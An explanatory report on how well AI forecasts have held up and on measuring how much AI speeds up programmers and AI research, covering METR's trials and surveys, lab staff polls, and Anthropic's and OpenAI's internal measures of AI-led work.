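Hardly any of these predictions come with a probability. An exception is DeepMind co-founder Legg, who for many years has kept his 50% date at around 2028 while other people's dates moved. But one outcome can't show whether 50% was right, and nobody has a long list of such forecasts from the same executive.

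AI Forecast Ledger shows how grading predictions can mislead when it ignores probabilities. By August 2026 it had settled 5 of its 12 predictions and counted only one as a hit, the AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it credited to Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky had said only that the chance was above 16%, so he may have thought a gold medal unlikely.

Vague terms cause just as much trouble. When Jeffries says that AI won't be doing "any job a human can do", he could mean that it won't do all of them or that it won't do any of them. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in 2025 that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons", which no test could confirm.

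Even a numerical prediction may be hard to judge. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By then, METR had put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, while the 80% horizon of the stronger Mythos model was about three hours. Whether he was right depends on whether an employer would accept success half the time.

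It can also be unclear whether a prediction that AI won't do something has failed. In mid-2026, Ajeya Cotra decided that AI had proved her wrong by getting a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had forecast it wouldn't do. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that when she looked more closely, the case was "a bit more ambiguous" than she had assumed.

Some forecasters also assess their own predictions. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take "a year or two". For someone who expects powerful AI in two years, that margin is as long as the forecast. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, went further in October, writing in *Import AI 477* that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity", but he didn't name a measurement that could show otherwise (Clark, 2026).

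Finally, the predictions that people collect aren't typical. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately picks the loudest. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection had overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking short-range predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. Suppose ten executives each honestly guess a date, and their guesses differ by a few years but are right on average. If newspapers quote the earliest guess, the famous prediction will be too early.

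### Why insiders might predict early dates

The obvious explanation is money, since, as Redwood Research points out, Amodei gains if people believe that AI is advancing quickly and that his predictions came true. The powerful-AI forecast fits this, because Anthropic worded it more cautiously in the formal submission than on the website. Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, more than Amodei's remarks in interviews.

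Commercial interest can't explain everything laboratory leaders say, though. In September 2026 Amodei argued that slowing AI by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the day the company announced its research intern. A cynic could answer that warning about a product's power also advertises the product.

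Better evidence against the commercial explanation is that people outside the companies also predicted progress too early. One user of X in Taylor's collection expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 37%. Another thought that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also too early in their predictions about coding benchmarks. LeCun, by contrast, predicted a long wait while working for a company that was itself promoting AI's potential.

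A second explanation is that optimists choose to work in AI, in which case their dates would be early even if they had learned nothing from their work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for signs of this in a collection of past predictions. The median date given by people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers, who seemed more optimistic than people outside the field. AI and AGI researchers also made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, so their views dominated the public record.

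AI Impacts concluded that experts' dates were probably too early by decades, but admitted that it couldn't rule out real expertise as the reason for the gaps. To estimate the bias, it assumed that most of the error lay with AGI researchers because they are far fewer than other people. But a small group can be right, and in the 2022 tournament AI specialists forecast benchmark results more accurately than generalists did. Selection is a good reason to expect insiders to lean towards early dates, but it doesn't establish whether those dates are wrong.

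Insiders may also know something that outsiders don't. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues extended the trends in their models' performance and predicted that within five years AI would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. This is his own retrospective account, but the group did publish the trends it relied on. More recently, staff at the companies said publicly that AI research was about to speed up, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic supports them.

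However, if insiders were optimistic mainly because they see models early, their forecasts should be most accurate on short-range questions about their own company. Amodei's code prediction, read narrowly, was a forecast of this kind, and it was still off by about a year. The most likely reason is that the outcome depended on how quickly his colleagues would change the way they worked, which a new model's test scores don't measure. Insiders may also be slow to notice changes in their own research. According to Europa Press, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its measurements arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

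All three explanations probably contribute. Comparing executives' public statements with their private statements to their boards would help to separate salesmanship from sincere belief, but outsiders seldom see the private ones.

### Direction, timing and adoption

Laboratory leaders have generally predicted the direction of change correctly. Claude came to write nearly all of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to agents. A reader who dismissed the code prediction in September 2025 because it had failed would have badly misjudged the following year.

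Laboratory leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early than too late. Musk's prediction of superintelligence in 2025 was wrong, and before the year ended he said that if it didn't arrive by then, it would come "next year for sure". OpenAI's forecast, however, was too late. In 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

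The largest errors concern how soon people and organisations change what they do. In autumn 2025 AI was writing about half of the merged code at Anthropic, but perhaps a quarter or less of production code elsewhere. Altman's prediction about agents has a similar problem. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. So an agent had joined at least one workforce by the end of 2025, but Cherny's own team had made it.

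In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said people should stop training radiologists because he thought deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't test his prediction about ability, since hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better.

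Adoption is sometimes faster than people expect. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Customers can start paying for a tool within days, while replacing a radiologist involves hospitals, insurers and courts. An insider's prediction of when a new capability will arrive therefore deserves more trust than the same person's prediction of when a profession will disappear.

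Two of the boldest laboratory predictions can be checked soon. Musk's second date is the end of December 2026, and Anthropic's is early 2027. Anyone who wants to score Anthropic's prediction should write down now which disciplines count as "most" and how an AI system could show that it matches a Nobel Prize winner in each.

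## How well people judge the speed-up they get from AI

Anyone who forecasts that AI will speed up AI research has to start with an estimate of how much it already does. Outsiders can't watch the work, so the estimate often comes from the people doing it. Small differences in the estimate matter. For example, if Kokotajlo had put AI's "coding uplift" at 1.5 in August 2026 instead of 2, his forecast date for an automated coder would have been five months later.

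Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* forecasts an automated coder in about four years. Its author would have said 1.3 years if he had believed that Anthropic's Mythos model had made the company's staff four times as productive, mainly because such a large effect would mean that AI was already more capable than he had thought.

Even a present speed-up from AI is hard to judge, because a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. She therefore gets little of the feedback that makes expert intuition reliable.

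### METR's trial with experienced programmers

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, at least on average. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

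Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. On those 136 they could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

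| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Prediction by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Prediction by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The programmers thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. They could still tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

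Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, perhaps because it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might have made it feel faster.

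The economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, although Becker and colleagues had described the trial to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories. So people made the programmers' mistake even when they were not doing the task themselves and knew a lot about AI.

Looking up earlier studies wouldn't have helped much either. Two previous experiments had found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, which average 38.5%, almost exactly what both groups of experts predicted. But participants in the first experiment wrote a very basic web server, which is a poor reference class for someone repairing a million-line project she has known for years.

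The trial was small, and its uncertainty ranged from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. It also tested tools that soon became outdated. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant warned that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The participant had also kept tasks out of the trial that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the work on which AI helped most.

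### The follow-up and its missing tasks

That problem became much worse in the second trial. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time when AI was allowed (range 38% less to 9% more). The newcomers took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more).

Both ranges are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

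One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she withholds the long task, the trial will measure no saving from AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for such gaps. It puts the overall speed-up at 6% in the raw results and 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown, and is redesigning the study.

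The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now. The first trial's finding about how well people judge their own speed-up may be less dated, but it rests on very few people. According to METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, that trial is the only known study to compare believed and measured speed-ups in the same people.

### Working faster and producing more value

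METR ran that survey between February and April 2026, with 349 people including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

The two figures can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a week on ordinary work at the usual speed and four hours using AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. That week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so they have worked 3.9 times as fast. If nobody had much need for the website, the value of the week's work has barely changed.

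Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It found public examples of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. They may have corrected a common error or overcorrected for it.

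Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The programmers in the first trial believed much the same at about that time, but measurements showed that AI had slowed them down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they may have been right. Still, agreement between two sets of self-reports is weak evidence that either is accurate. The survey sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

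### Staff surveys in risk decisions

Anthropic has used surveys of this kind to help judge whether its models are dangerous. One risk it tracks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up, and it uses a doubling of the overall pace of progress as a threshold. According to METR's survey report, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. For Mythos, Anthropic polled 130 staff on Slack. Anthropic (2025) had done more thorough research in August 2025, combining a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and data on how they used Claude.

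The figure of four times that worried Redwood Research came from the Mythos poll. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the question or how long people had spent on it. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed, or as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because large teams are harder to coordinate. Staff may also have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, and some of those tasks may be like the website.

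Anthropic concluded that it was well short of the threshold, because doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood's estimate was far lower. If *L* is how many times faster staff work, and computing power grows no faster than before, its formula is roughly

overall pace = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent accounts for the computing power that experiments need. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With *L* at 4, the overall pace is about 1.75 times normal, and it reaches twice normal when *L* is about 5.3. Redwood guessed that *L* was only about 1.55, which makes the overall pace 1.18 times normal.

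The formula is uncertain too. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If staff really work four times as fast, these exponents give an overall pace of 1.3 to 2.1 times normal. So Anthropic couldn't tell from even a perfectly accurate survey whether it had crossed the threshold.

Redwood wants companies to question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about forecasting. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce. Both suggestions seem sensible, though a manager can't see what would have happened without AI either.

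Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside check from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests that Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the speed-up.

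If they had, Anthropic underestimated AI's effect, the opposite of the mistake the programmers made in the first trial. METR had extensive access, but it says in its accompanying assessment that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are both still very uncertain.

### Measuring the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that doesn't depend on asking staff how productive they feel. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

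1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories.
2. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

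On this measure, Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is the level below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

The 26% is a share of the work, not a speed-up. If the tasks Claude led took no human time and everything else went at the old speed, staff would need 74% of the time they used to, so they would work about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks. It could be lower because people have to supervise Claude and may give it some tasks they would otherwise skip.

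The rise since February is also hard to interpret. If Claude was already doing almost enough of the work on many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement could have made it the leader on all of them within a few months. And Claude is rating its own work, although Anthropic used separate copies for the research and the rating. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like these.

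OpenAI instead tracks the share of research tasks that its agents complete without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are also estimates. OpenAI said in its September report that it used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If they pick tasks they expect an agent to manage, the rate will be higher than it would be across all their work. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, as OpenAI's researchers seem to be doing, the rate will understate the improvement.

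The time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. With a 46% success rate, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, so she works about 1.4 times as fast. With a 23% success rate, she saves only about 11 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the lower rate makes her slower than working without AI, as happened to the programmers in METR's first trial.

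OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Its researchers have been posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding advice sessions as attendance fell. This suggests that agents solve problems that used to hold researchers up. But OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures, because the tasks AI can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

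*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the evidence available to outsiders isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of it comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Better measurements would settle some disagreements between forecasters but not others. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if any two-year period before 2029 brought as much of it as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR defined progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

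The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, or they may have thought it wouldn't make much difference. With only eight experts, their median could also have stayed nearly the same by chance.

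Both groups thought they would learn little from a high score on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected such a score by 2027. A test is most useful for settling a disagreement when the two sides expect different results.

METR asked superforecasters and experts how likely four extreme changes to society were, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume that AI progress had tripled in speed, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed about that and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

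The last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. For the answer to be yes, AI progress would have to average three times its 2018–2024 pace over 2027 and 2028. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the company's earlier pace.
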